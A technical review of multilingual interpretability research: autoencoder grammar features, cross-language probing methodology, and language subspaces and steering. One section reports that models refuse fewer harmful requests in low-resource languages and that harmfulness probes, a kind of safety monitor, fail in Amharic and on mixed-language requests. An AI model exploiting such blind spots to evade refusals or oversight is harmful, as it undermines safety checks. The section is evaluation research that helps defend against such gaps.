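A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so two languages can use the same neuron without sharing a grammatical category. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used sparse autoencoders to look for more specific units. They studied Llama 3 8B, whose training text is more than 90% English, and Aya 23 8B, using the 23 languages Aya covers. Each autoencoder represented the middle layer's hidden states using about 33,000 features.

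They first fitted a linear probe for each language and each grammatical value, such as "plural" or "past tense". As its input, the probe received the sum of the hidden states of all the tokens in a sentence. Brinkmann and colleagues then estimated how strongly each autoencoder feature influenced the probe's output. The estimate multiplies the slope of the output with respect to a feature by the change in that feature's activity:

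effect ≈ slope × (changed activity − original activity)

The slope can vary between the two activities, so they combined estimates from several points along the way. They kept the 32 most influential features for each language and value, and compared these sets across languages.

Overlap (the number of features in all the sets divided by the number in at least one) reached about 50% for some values. Two languages with that much overlap would share about 21 of the 32 features in each set. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. As in the neuron study, categories found in many languages, such as number, had greater overlap.

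Some features might influence any probe, such as by tracking sentence length, and these would inflate the overlap. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore compared the multilingual features of different grammatical values and found an average overlap of 13.9%. Masculine and singular shared 40.6%, but these often occur in the same word, such as the French *il* ("he"). Most of the features thus seem specific to some part of grammar.

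The results for Llama and Aya were largely similar, although Aya was trained on a more even mix of languages. Brinkmann and colleagues take this as evidence that a large training corpus can produce shared grammar even if it is mostly English. Two models are too few to establish that size matters more than balance, but the results make it unlikely that shared grammatical features require a balanced corpus.

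To test how much the probes depended on shared features, Brinkmann and colleagues deleted every feature that was among the top 32 in at least two languages. The probes' average accuracy on Llama fell to 61%, which they describe as close to chance. Deleting only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop. However, they ranked the features by the strength of their effect as well as by the number of languages, so the comparison can't fully separate how multilingual a feature is from how influential it is.

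They also tried to change the models' translations by raising one feature for each of three values (masculine, singular and past tense) far above its usual level during generation. The sentences came from pairs that differ in one respect, such as "When Mary is in the bed, she sleeps" and "When Mary was in the bed, she slept". The models translated between English, French, German and Turkish, with 64 examples per setting. The gender tests left out Turkish because it has no grammatical gender.

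Brinkmann and colleagues scored the result by feeding the finished translation back into the model and checking whether the probe's label had changed. A single feature was often enough to change the label, for example from present to past tense, though for some categories it was often not enough. The labels from the other grammatical probes usually stayed the same, so the changes were fairly precise.

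However, raising a feature too far could produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely, and the right level had to be found separately for each category and language. If a feature played the same role in every language, one level might have worked for all of them.

### How good is the autoencoder evidence?

The autoencoders learned from 250 million tokens of mostly English text, which may have favoured shared features. English text does little to help an autoencoder learn a feature for Turkish case endings, for example. Information about those endings would tend to be in the part of the hidden state that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so the overlap figures would not include it.

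Brinkmann and colleagues checked this in nine languages by replacing Llama's hidden states with the reconstructions. They scored the model's predictions on a scale where 1 means no loss and 0 means the predictions were as bad as with the states set to zero. English and French both scored 0.93, Turkish 0.85 and Chinese 0.81. The features work outside English, but they miss more information in some of the languages least like English, so the overlap is probably somewhat overestimated.

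Autoencoders can also find language-specific features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders trained on multilingual text to find 540 such features in Llama 3.2 1B, each tied to one of 15 languages. Most were in the middle and late layers, while features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. Brinkmann and colleagues examined only the middle layer, so their figures may not hold closer to the output. Andrylie and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 2 with autoencoders trained mainly on English, so training them this way does not hide every language-specific feature.

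The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on Llama 3 8B that differed only in these weights. Each had 131,000 features, of which only 30% were shared between runs. This can't by itself create overlap between languages, because Brinkmann and colleagues used the same autoencoder for all the languages in a model. But another run might give a different percentage of overlap, or split a multilingual plural feature into several narrower ones.

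Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give some reason to think that the most important features would reappear if an autoencoder were retrained. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, and a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Features that reappeared almost every time mattered most for GPT-2's predictions and often responded to phrases or grammatical constructions. Those that rarely reappeared mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. Together, these rarer features still covered much the same subspace in each run, though they divided it up differently. A feature that responds to plurals in many languages resembles the stable kind, but GPT-2 is a small, mainly English model, so the comparison is indirect.

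Autoencoders can find seemingly meaningful features even in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, another language model could explain what the features responded to about as well as it could for a trained network. But the features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, and they did not become more abstract in deeper layers. Such a feature might pick up the plural *-s* in English and French, but is unlikely to pick up both *-s* and the Turkish *-ler*. An untrained control, like the one Chi and colleagues used for syntax trees, would show how much of the overlap comes from shared tokens.

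*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports results that are harder to dismiss. It compares ordinary autoencoders with ones trained while some of their weights were held at or near random values. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well their features could be explained, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a probe could use only a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 when features were used to edit a model's behaviour. The tests included layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the same model and layer number that Brinkmann and colleagues used.

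So a feature can be easy to explain and useful for steering without being a unit that the model itself uses. If one feature, even a fairly arbitrary one, influences the plural probes in German and Turkish but not the tense probes, the two languages' states must still have something in common. This is better evidence for a shared direction or subspace for number than for a single "plural" feature in the model.

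The deletion experiment has a different weakness, because it measured the probes and not the model's own output. On the project page, Brinkmann and colleagues say the model's ability to predict grammatical properties fell to near chance, but the paper reports this only for the probes. They chose the features to delete for their influence on those probes, so some loss of accuracy was to be expected. They also noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had no similar effect on the model's output.

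The steering test concerns the model's output and is the better evidence that later layers respond to these features in several languages. But it pushed the features to levels that don't normally occur, so it doesn't show how much the model relies on them in ordinary text. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* cites the problems with random networks and unstable features as reasons to avoid autoencoders. Its own method also finds directions for number and gender agreement that work across languages.

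## When can probe scores be compared across languages?

Probe scores can be compared fairly between languages only if the tests are equally hard and the probes had the same chance to learn. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) probed mBERT for parts of speech in eleven languages. Given a word's hidden state, the probe's remaining uncertainty about its part of speech averaged 0.10 bits in Czech and 0.76 bits in Marathi. mBERT may well represent Marathi less clearly, since it learned from much less Marathi text. But the Czech probe was also trained on 1,173,281 words, compared with 2,997 for the Marathi probe.

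### Treebank size, genre and annotation

In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) cite a study of syntax probes on mBERT in 13 languages. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between a language's score and the size of its treebank was 0.50, so in about three out of four pairs of languages, the one with the larger treebank scored higher. Their own probe predicted the correct head and label for 80% of German words but only 68% of English words, although mBERT was trained on more English text than German. They attribute the lower English score to the relatively small English treebank. Genre may also matter, because the German sentences come from technology news and the English ones from blogs, emails, reviews and other web text.

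Sampling the same number of examples in every language corrects for unequal dataset sizes. *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-Probe* (Ravishankar, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2019) used 120,000 Wikipedia sentences per task in each of five languages, with the same classifier settings throughout. Using Wikipedia also kept the genre roughly the same across languages, but it made the task of identifying a sentence's top-level structure unusable because encyclopedia sentences varied too little. An automatic parser supplied the labels for several other tasks, so labelling errors could still differ between languages.

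*Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) presents the largest of these suites, with 247 tasks in 42 languages. Each task covers one grammatical feature of one part of speech, such as the tense of English verbs, and has 2,000 words for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. With only 200 test words, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the results can't reliably separate languages whose scores are only a few points apart.

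Requiring equal conditions also excludes many languages. Acs and colleagues dropped Korean because its largest treebanks use a different set of tags, and Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese because their treebanks have too little grammatical annotation. They dropped eleven others for lack of data. Slavic languages supply almost a third of the remaining tasks. Ravishankar and colleagues left out Arabic partly because its Wikipedia was too small, and all five of their languages are European. The fairest comparisons are therefore between similar languages, but these comparisons are the least informative about how widely a model shares its representations.

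Probe scores are easier to compare when languages share an annotation scheme. *Universal and Independent* (2022) describes a framework that puts every category and language in Universal Dependencies into one format for probing. But the same label can still involve different tasks in different languages. Acs and colleagues give two reasons why mBERT scores only 67% on the case of German proper nouns. First, the article usually shows a German noun's case, while the noun itself rarely changes. Second, treebanks mark every word of a multiword name as a proper noun, so a probe may have to find the case of an arbitrary part of a name.

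LINSPECTOR, an earlier suite, has 15 tasks in 24 languages, according to *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021). Acs and colleagues point out that it includes only frequent words and leaves out ambiguous forms, such as the English "read", which can be present or past. Leaving out ambiguous forms makes the test easier, especially in languages that have many of them. This matters less when researchers compare two models on the same language, because the test is the same for both. *Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models* (2025) makes this kind of comparison with LINSPECTOR in fifteen languages.

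### More languages or more examples?

Training size can also create a false difference between methods. In Goworek and Dubossarsky's word-sense experiments, the multilingual training set had 122,400 examples and the English one had 15,100. Cutting both to 8,750 lowered the multilingual model's average accuracy by 3 to 5% on each of four groups of test sets, while the English model's changed by at most 1.5%.

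The multilingual set also included examples in most of the test languages, which the single-language sets mostly lacked. The English model did better once Goworek and Dubossarsky removed both advantages.

They conclude that multilingual training has no benefit of its own, but their results support this only in comparison with training on English alone. The multilingual model outperformed a model trained on the same amount of German on all seven test sets in languages new to both models. English examples may have been better training material for XLM-R. Someone who didn't know in advance which single language would work best might still prefer a mixture.

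### Classes and floors

Hungarian nouns have 18 cases in the data of Acs and colleagues, so guessing among equally common cases would be right less than 6% of the time, while guessing between singular and plural would be right half the time. If one class is three times as common as the other, always choosing it would be right 75% of the time. Acs and colleagues reduced this imbalance by discarding rare classes and limiting the ratio between classes to three to one.

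Pimentel and colleagues instead measured how much uncertainty the hidden state removes. If H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T beforehand and H(T | R) is what remains given the representation R, the proportion removed is

1 − H(T | R) / H(T)

For parts of speech, this is 97% in Czech and 76% in Marathi. The calculation corrects for the number of classes and their balance, but not for the Marathi probe's lack of training data.

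It also doesn't show how much of the result a simpler system could achieve. Acs and colleagues therefore trained a small network on the spelling of the same sentences, with no pretraining. Its score serves as a floor. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading each score between a floor, which simple information can reach, and a ceiling, which all the available information can reach:

share of headroom = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

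The table applies this to four of mBERT's results, taking 100% as the ceiling.

| Task | mBERT | Spelling network | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish, gender of nouns | 71.2% | 69.5% | 6% |
| German, gender of proper nouns | 70.4% | 53.5% | 36% |
| Hindi, gender of proper nouns | 70.4% | 60.9% | 24% |
| Albanian, case of nouns | 69.0% | 67.8% | 4% |

mBERT's raw scores are similar on all four tasks, but its Irish and Albanian scores are barely above those of a network trained only on 2,000 labelled examples. A perfect score is probably impossible on some of these tasks, so the true shares may be higher.

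Pimentel and colleagues used a stronger baseline, fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. mBERT's states contained more usable information about parts of speech than fastText's vectors in only five of the eleven languages, partly because most words nearly always have the same part of speech. For the grammatical relation between two words, where context matters more, mBERT did better in all eleven languages, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

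They also argue that a hidden state can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence it is computed from. A perfect probe with unlimited data would therefore measure how ambiguous a language's words are, and nothing about the model. Real probes measure how easily a limited classifier can extract the information from a limited number of examples, so comparing their scores across languages makes sense only if those limits are the same.

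### Familiar words and familiar sentences

A probe can score well by memorising words. Suppose that every word always has the same label, and that a probe recalls the labels of words it saw in training and assigns the most common label to all others. Pimentel and colleagues give its accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − (share of unseen words × error rate of the most common label)

Suppose a probe memorizes the label of each training word and guesses the most common label for new words. If that guess is right 25% of the time and 10% of test words are new, the probe scores 92.5%. If 40% are new, it scores 70%. Languages such as Finnish have many forms of each word, so more of their test words will be new, and their scores will be lower even if the model represents grammar equally well. Acs and colleagues avoid this by never using the same target word in both training and testing.

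A syntax probe can also rely on meaning, for instance by predicting that "mouse" depends on "chased" because the two words often occur together. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) tested this in English by replacing real words with invented ones. Arps and colleagues extended the idea to Arabic, English, French, German and Russian, but they replaced each noun, verb, adjective or adverb with another real one that occurs in the same grammatical setting elsewhere in the treebank. The new sentences make no sense but should have the same syntax trees as the originals.

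On these sentences, the mBERT probe kept 94 to 96% of its original score in four languages and 85% in Arabic. The probe for mGPT, a multilingual decoder, kept 88 to 91% in the same four languages and 75% in Arabic. Most of the score therefore doesn't depend on plausible word combinations. The larger drop in Arabic may mean that the probes relied more on meaning there, or that the Arabic nonsense was less grammatical. In a formal evaluation that did not include Arabic or Russian, people judged 73% of the German sentences, 78% of the English and 87% of the French to be grammatical.

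### Split words and settings tuned on the source language

When a tokenizer splits a word into several tokens, the word has several hidden states, and the probe needs a rule for combining them or choosing one. In the data of Acs and colleagues, mBERT's tokenizer produced an average of 1.9 tokens per word, ranging from 1.7 in English to 2.6 in Belarusian. The words they probed averaged 3.1 tokens, because endings make words longer. The last token's state worked better than the first's in 98% of tasks, so a study that always used the first token would put languages with long words and informative endings at a disadvantage. Acs and colleagues used validation data to choose between the two for each task. Another check would be to compare only words split into the same number of tokens.

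Choices made on the source language can have a similar effect. Researchers often stop training a probe when its score on validation data stops improving. If those data are in English, training stops at the best point for English, which may be too early or too late for Hindi. A layer or threshold chosen on English data may also be wrong for Hindi. Goworek and Dubossarsky set each model's threshold on its training language, and their Hindi-trained XLM-R was right on only 54% of one French test set, where guessing gives 50%. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model failed to distinguish French word senses or its threshold was unsuitable for French.

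Ravishankar and colleagues instead stopped aligning each sentence encoder they probed with English when its accuracy on validation data in its own language stopped improving. This treats languages more equally but needs labelled data in each one, so it could not be used in a strict zero-shot test. Fixing the layer and the length of training in advance avoids this problem, and using AUROC removes the threshold from the comparison.

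### Can models recognise harmful requests in low-resource languages?

Several of these problems arise in a dispute about why chatbots answer more harmful requests in languages with little training text. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but 43.9% in six low-resource ones. The models may not represent the harm in the low-resource requests, or they may represent it but still not refuse.

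Aziz and colleagues took the difference between the mean hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts in the ten high-resource languages and scored other prompts along that direction. AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all. Some languages had a high AUROC even though the models refused few harmful requests. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages still scored higher than harmless ones, but their scores were lower overall, so a threshold set on high-resource languages missed many harmful prompts. Resetting the threshold with only one or two labelled prompts of each kind often improved detection.

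Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that AUROC depends on which harmless prompts a researcher chooses. A probe that detects violent words can distinguish a request for a weapon from a request for a recipe without representing harm. They fitted probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages, using two sets of data. The easy set combined harmful instructions from a collection called AdvBench with ordinary instructions from another, Alpaca. The hard set came from XSTest, in which harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B:

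| Language | Resource level | AUROC, easy set | AUROC, hard set | Drop | Translation score (chrF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 100.0 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 72.8 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 76.6 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.035 | 62.4 |
| Vietnamese | middle | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.019 | 67.6 |
| Arabic | middle | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.039 | 67.7 |
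| Hindi | middle | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.069 | 72.0 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.204 | 61.9 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.208 | 68.6 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.416 | 55.5 |

The average drop in AUROC across the three low-resource languages was 0.276, and in Aya Expanse 8B it was 0.251. Moving the threshold can't reverse this drop, because AUROC doesn't depend on any single threshold. The 95% confidence interval for Amharic, 0.496 to 0.601, includes 0.5, the AUROC of random guessing.

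Balani and Panda translated the prompts by machine, so poor translations could explain the drop. To check, they translated the hard prompts back into English and compared them with the originals using chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. The correlation between chrF and the drop was −0.75 with Amharic, but −0.46 and not statistically significant without it. A better argument against this explanation is that Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had almost the same chrF, yet the drop in Telugu was five times that in Arabic and eleven times that in Vietnamese. Swahili and Mandarin show the same pattern.

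Tokenizer fertility is harder to rule out. Balani and Panda measured it as tokens per word of the English original, and for Qwen it ranged from 1.07 in Mandarin to 8.19 in Telugu. After they controlled for chrF, resource level still correlated with the drop at 0.70. Controlling for fertility as well reduced this to 0.28, which was not significant. Hindi is evidence that fertility is not the whole explanation, since it had slightly higher fertility than Amharic in Qwen but a drop only a sixth as large. Nine languages are too few to separate the effects of fertility and resource level.

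### How strong is the objection?

Balani and Panda probably misdescribe the 200 harmful prompts from XSTest, calling them "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones", which would make both classes harmless. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts made from them by small edits. For example, one pair asks about killing a Python process and killing a person. Balani and Panda's classes are the same sizes, and their English probe separated them almost perfectly, so they probably used the right labels.

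The comparison has more serious weaknesses. Balani and Panda replaced the harmful prompts as well as the harmless ones, so the drop isn't due to the look-alikes alone. For each set, they also used the layer that worked best in English, which in Qwen was layer 13 for the easy prompts and layer 23 for the hard ones. Part of the drop could come from languages being less alike at layer 23.

XSTest also translates badly because many of its safe prompts depend on English idioms or double meanings, such as "kill time" or "a can of coke". A literal translation can turn a harmless prompt into a strange or threatening one. Translating the result back into English may restore the original wording, and chrF would then not detect the error. Such mistakes are probably more common in Amharic than in French.

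The probe was also trained on all the English prompts and tested on translations of the same prompts. With 450 examples and 3,584 numbers per hidden state, it could easily fit peculiarities of individual prompts. If a French translation has nearly the same hidden state as its English original, the probe can succeed by matching the two. The contrast between French and Amharic may therefore partly reflect how closely the model aligns translations in general.

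The objection does not undermine Aziz and colleagues' narrower claim that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. They tested this claim on the same kind of prompts that the models failed to refuse. Balani and Panda did not measure refusals, but they give good reason to doubt that a high AUROC against unrelated harmless prompts means the model represents harm as well in Amharic as in English. The problem isn't confined to low-resource languages. Balani and Panda cite a 2026 study by Schwarz in which more closely matched prompts lowered AUROC from above 0.99 to between 0.59 and 0.69, without any change of language. A better test would use look-alike prompts written by native speakers.

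Training the probe on more languages may not help. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) retrained a harmfulness probe on ten languages and tested it on requests that switch between languages. The probe performed near chance, and retraining lowered its average AUROC by 0.006. This result may not apply to requests written entirely in Amharic, which are a different problem from mixed-language requests.

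Li and colleagues also found flaws in their older data. In one scenario, the numbers attached to items were correlated with the labels, and some requests appeared in both the training and test sets. In another, response length alone predicted whether a response was safe, with an AUROC of 0.995 for Llama. For a later experiment, they fixed the numbering and kept all versions of a request in the same set.

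### Truth in mixed Hindi and English

Probes for truth need the same checks. Garg recomputed a well-known English result using only short sequences of characters and words from each statement. For statements comparing two numbers, this text-only floor reached 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe trained and tested on them shows little about the model. When Garg trained on number comparisons and tested on statements about what Spanish words mean, the floor was 0.49 and the published probe scored 0.97. This is strong evidence that the probe transfers between topics, though all the statements are in English.

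In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) tested how well probes transfer to Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people in India type. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages, and Singh labelled an answer faithful if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer. Probes trained on Hindi or English separated faithful from unfaithful answers in Hinglish with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.99. The Hindi probes did better than the English ones in all six comparisons.

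The Hindi advantage may come from shared content. Singh made the Hinglish items by replacing some words in the Hindi items with English ones, so the Hindi probes were trained on nearly the same passages and questions. The AUROC for Mistral on Hinglish is also imprecise, because the model gave faithful answers to at most 22 of the 2,242 questions (fewer than 1%).

The English probes scored higher in Hinglish (0.88 to 0.94) than in English (0.77 to 0.84). A model is unlikely to represent truth more clearly in artificial Hinglish, so the Hinglish test was probably easier. The labelling may be one reason, because a correct answer in English would share no words with a Hindi reference answer and would be labelled unfaithful. Singh's results show that the probes detect something that helps predict these labels in both languages, but showing that it is truth would require natural Hinglish and human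 judgments.

### A checklist for comparing languages

- **Sample sizes:** Use the same number of training and test examples in every language, and give a margin of error for each score.
- **Sources:** Take the text from one genre, and check that the labels mean the same thing. If an automatic parser or another model produced them, measure its errors in each language.
- **Classes:** Match the number and balance of classes where possible. Report AUROC beside accuracy, with the size of the smaller class.
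- **Floors:** In each language, fit the same probe to an untrained network, and fit simple classifiers to spelling, word counts and text length.
- **Overlap:** Keep target words out of both training and test sets. If the test items are translations, keep every version of an item on the same side of the split.
- **Tokenization:** Report fertility and try more than one way of combining a word's hidden states.
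- **Settings:** Fix the layer, threshold and stopping rule in advance, or show results for every layer. Say so if any choice used labelled data in the target language.
- **Translations:** Have fluent speakers check that each translated item still deserves its label, since a good back-translation score doesn't guarantee this.
- **Look-alikes:** Include negative examples that resemble the positive ones in topic, wording and length. When comparing easy and hard negatives, keep the positives and the layer the same.
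- **Number of languages:** Treat the language as the unit of analysis when explaining differences between languages. Thousands of prompts in nine languages still give only nine data points.

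## Where is a text's language encoded, and what is left when that is removed?

A simple classifier can nearly always identify a text's language from a model's hidden states. The usual explanation is that a hidden state is the sum of a language part, which is the same for every text in that language, and a language-neutral part, which depends on the content.

The language centroid is the simplest estimate of the language part, because averaging over many texts evens out their differences in topic. Centring, which subtracts the centroid, should then leave the language-neutral part. But a centroid also contains anything else the sampled texts have in common. If the Hindi texts are mostly about cricket and the English ones about politics, centring also removes part of the difference in topic. Bayazit and colleagues mention that researchers can also mistake script, tokenization and domain for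 language identity.

### Centring mBERT and XLM-R

Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, proposed centring as a general way to make mBERT's states more language-neutral. They tested it further and on more models in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020). For each of 73 languages, they sampled 110,000 Wikipedia sentences and averaged the token states of each sentence into one vector. A linear classifier identified the language of new sentences with 96.0% accuracy at mBERT's best layer, compared with 1.4% for guessing. FastText, a dedicated language identifier, reached 91.8% after retraining on the same data. Centring lowered the classifier's accuracy only to 85.3% in mBERT, and from 95.0% to 84.6% in XLM-R.

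Libovický and colleagues suggest that common function words and structures reveal a text's language. They also suspect that mBERT encodes the language partly because its training included deciding whether two sentences were adjacent in a text. XLM-R was not trained on this task, but the language can be identified from its states almost as well, so the task can't be the main reason.

The 85.3% after centring is surprisingly high. If all languages have exactly the same mean, a linear classifier trained in the standard way learns to ignore the hidden state and performs at chance. In case (c) of the earlier two-dimensional example, no straight line can separate the languages after centring, though a flexible classifier still could by checking which coordinate is 0. The result therefore suggests that the subtracted centroids did not quite match the averages of the vectors the classifier received,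 since small mismatches can add up over 768 dimensions.

Two other results support this. Libovický and colleagues also centred static word vectors, which stay the same in every sentence. The vectors' developers had aligned them across 44 languages using bilingual dictionaries. Centring lowered accuracy from 99.5% to 2.3%, the same as guessing. In the 2019 version of the mBERT experiment, centring lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 28.5%. The size of the effect evidently depends on details of the procedure, so the 85.3% is a poor measure of how much information about language lies outside the centroid.

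Centring had a clearer benefit for finding translations. Libovický and colleagues took 3,000 sentences in Czech, English, French, German, Hindi and Russian, and matched each sentence's vector with the nearest one in another language. Centring raised the share of correct matches from 77.6% to 83.8% in mBERT and from 88.3% to 92.3% in XLM-R. A linear map into the English space, fitted on 500 to 3,000 translated sentences per language pair, raised it to 98.3% in mBERT and 99.6% in XLM-R. The map can rotate and stretch the space, so most of the errors left after centring came from differences that no shift can correct.

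Picking out a translation among 3,000 sentences requires only a rough match in meaning. Libovický and colleagues also used the distance between an English sentence and its machine translation into German to predict how much correction the translation needed. The correlation was 0.005 after centring and 0.163 with the fitted map. After centring, mBERT's representations still contain enough information to identify what a sentence is about, but not enough to judge the quality of a translation.

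### Moving states from one language to another

To find XLM-R's subspace for a language A, Chang and colleagues computed the centroid μ_A from 262,000 token states and applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks directions by how much of the variation they account for. The matrix V_A has the top directions as its columns. The median language needed 335 of the 768 dimensions to cover most of its variation. To project a state x onto the subspace of language A, they computed

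Proj_A(x) = V_A V_Aᵀ (x − μ_A) + μ_A

This subtracts the centroid, discards everything outside the chosen directions and adds the centroid back.

Chang and colleagues then let the model continue from the projected states and measured its perplexity, which rises as its predictions get worse. Projecting a language's states onto its own subspace usually raised perplexity only slightly, so the discarded dimensions mattered little. Projecting them onto another language's subspace raised it much more. But when they first shifted the other subspace to pass through μ_A, perplexity in the middle layers was only moderately higher than with the language's own subspace. This agrees with the close geometric match they found between centred subspaces. It also shows that the directions languages share carry information XLM-R needs for its predictions.

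If the additive hypothesis is right, swapping centroids should change the language. Chang and colleagues did this by moving a state from language A to language B, which amounts to

new state = V_B V_Bᵀ (x − μ_A) + μ_B

Before the change, 10% of the predicted tokens belonged to language B's vocabulary, because languages share some tokens. Afterwards 47% did, and the share from language A's vocabulary fell from 75% to 21%. Adding μ_B − μ_A without the projection had a smaller effect. The test checks only whether a predicted token exists in language B, so XLM-R may have predicted the wrong word in the right language. The sample also favours finding similarity between languages, since 52 of the 88 are Indo-European and only two are African.

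Similar shifts control the output language of newer decoder models. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, searched each layer for the principal component that best separates two languages, then shifted the states along it during generation. In layer 18 of Qwen 3.5 2B, this turned almost entirely English output into text with 99.4% Chinese characters. A shift of the same size in a random direction produced 2.7%. The method worked in seven models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, but the best layers varied, and strong shifts in late layers often made the text repetitive.

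*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares several ways of steering a model into a language while keeping its answer relevant. Adding a constant offset, the difference between mean states, consistently worked better than using language-specific neurons, probe directions or autoencoder features. This makes the offset a good tool for changing the output language, but doesn't show that it contains everything the model encodes about language.

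### Deleting directions

Centring requires knowing the language of every text. It also adjusts only the mean, so states can still vary along the directions that distinguish languages. Stronger methods delete such directions altogether. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular directions of length 1, deleting them from a hidden state h gives

h′ = h − U Uᵀ h

The main methods choose what to delete in different ways:

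- Removing the top singular direction, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2021, starts from a matrix of all the vectors in one language. SVD finds the direction that accounts for most of this matrix, and the method deletes it. Because nobody has centred the vectors, this direction tends to point towards the centroid. Each language has its own U, so the method still requires language labels.
- A low-rank language subspace contains the directions along which the centroids of many languages differ. Eleven centroids give at most ten such directions. The same U serves every language, so no labels are necessary once someone has fitted it.
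- Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to identify the language, deletes the directions it relies on, trains another classifier on what remains and repeats.
- LEACE, a method for linear erasure, calculates in one step the smallest change to the states that leaves linear classifiers no better than guessing. It does this by making the means of all languages equal, and it takes account of correlations between dimensions, so its formula is more complicated than the one above.

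In 2020, Gonen and colleagues used INLP to split mBERT's states into a component that identifies the language and one from which linear classifiers cannot identify it. They concluded that mBERT has both a language-encoding component and a cross-lingual one. However, linear methods recovered only some of what mBERT had learned about word translations, so the split does not fully describe what its languages share.

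Another option is to train the model to remove language information from its representations. Libovický and colleagues continued mBERT's training while rewarding it for making language classifiers fail. A new classifier still identified the language from averaged states with 95.1% accuracy, and translation matching became slightly worse.

### Is the offset constant?

If the additive hypothesis were exactly true, translating a text from English into Hindi would always move its hidden state by the same vector, the difference between the two languages' centroids. A subspace containing all the differences between centroids would then capture the whole movement.

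Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how much it captures. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters the same mathematics problems in eleven languages and fitted the subspace on one collection of problems. For a movement v between two translations, the captured share is

‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖²

On a second collection, the ten-dimensional subspace captured the smallest share of the movement, only 24 to 45%, at a layer a little over halfway through each model. More than half of the movement at that layer was not a fixed offset between languages.

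A poor fit between the two collections is not the whole explanation. Punglia and colleagues built another subspace from the differences between translations of individual problems and tested it on new problems from the same collection. In layer 18 of Qwen2.5 7B, ten dimensions captured 48% and a hundred captured 74%. But they used only the state of the prompt's last token. An average over all the tokens in a text, as in the mBERT experiments, might change more regularly.

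They then deleted each subspace from the states for the second collection. A classifier trained before the deletion often failed. For the subspace built from centroids, its accuracy at the chosen layers fell to between 24 and 36% in three of the four models. But a classifier trained after the deletion was still more than 99.7% accurate. Since a linear classifier relies on differences between means, the centroids for the second collection presumably still differed along directions that were missing from the subspaces fitted on the first. Deleting a subspace fitted on one kind of text may therefore not remove information about language from another kind.

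### Does removing the language help?

The clearest benefit of removing language information is in searching documents in many languages. Search models often prefer documents in the language of the query. *SHIFT* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which ten of the top fourteen results for an English query were irrelevant English documents, although a relevant document existed in each of fourteen languages.

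They compared centring and the removal of the top singular direction with their own method, which leaves the English query unchanged and shifts the documents towards English. The method subtracts from each document's vector a multiple α of the average difference between the document's language and English. The table shows average scores on four collections, where 1 means all the relevant documents are ranked at the top.

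| Search model | No change | Centring | Top direction removed | Shift towards English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 0.633 | 0.721 | 0.722 | 0.737 |
| embeddinggemma-300m | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.764 | 0.765 |
| bge-m3 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.711 | 0.717 |

All three methods helped most in multilingual-e5-large, which had the strongest language preference. Part of the shift's lead there may come from tuning, because Jang and colleagues chose α = 0.6 after seeing the scores, while centring had no setting to tune.

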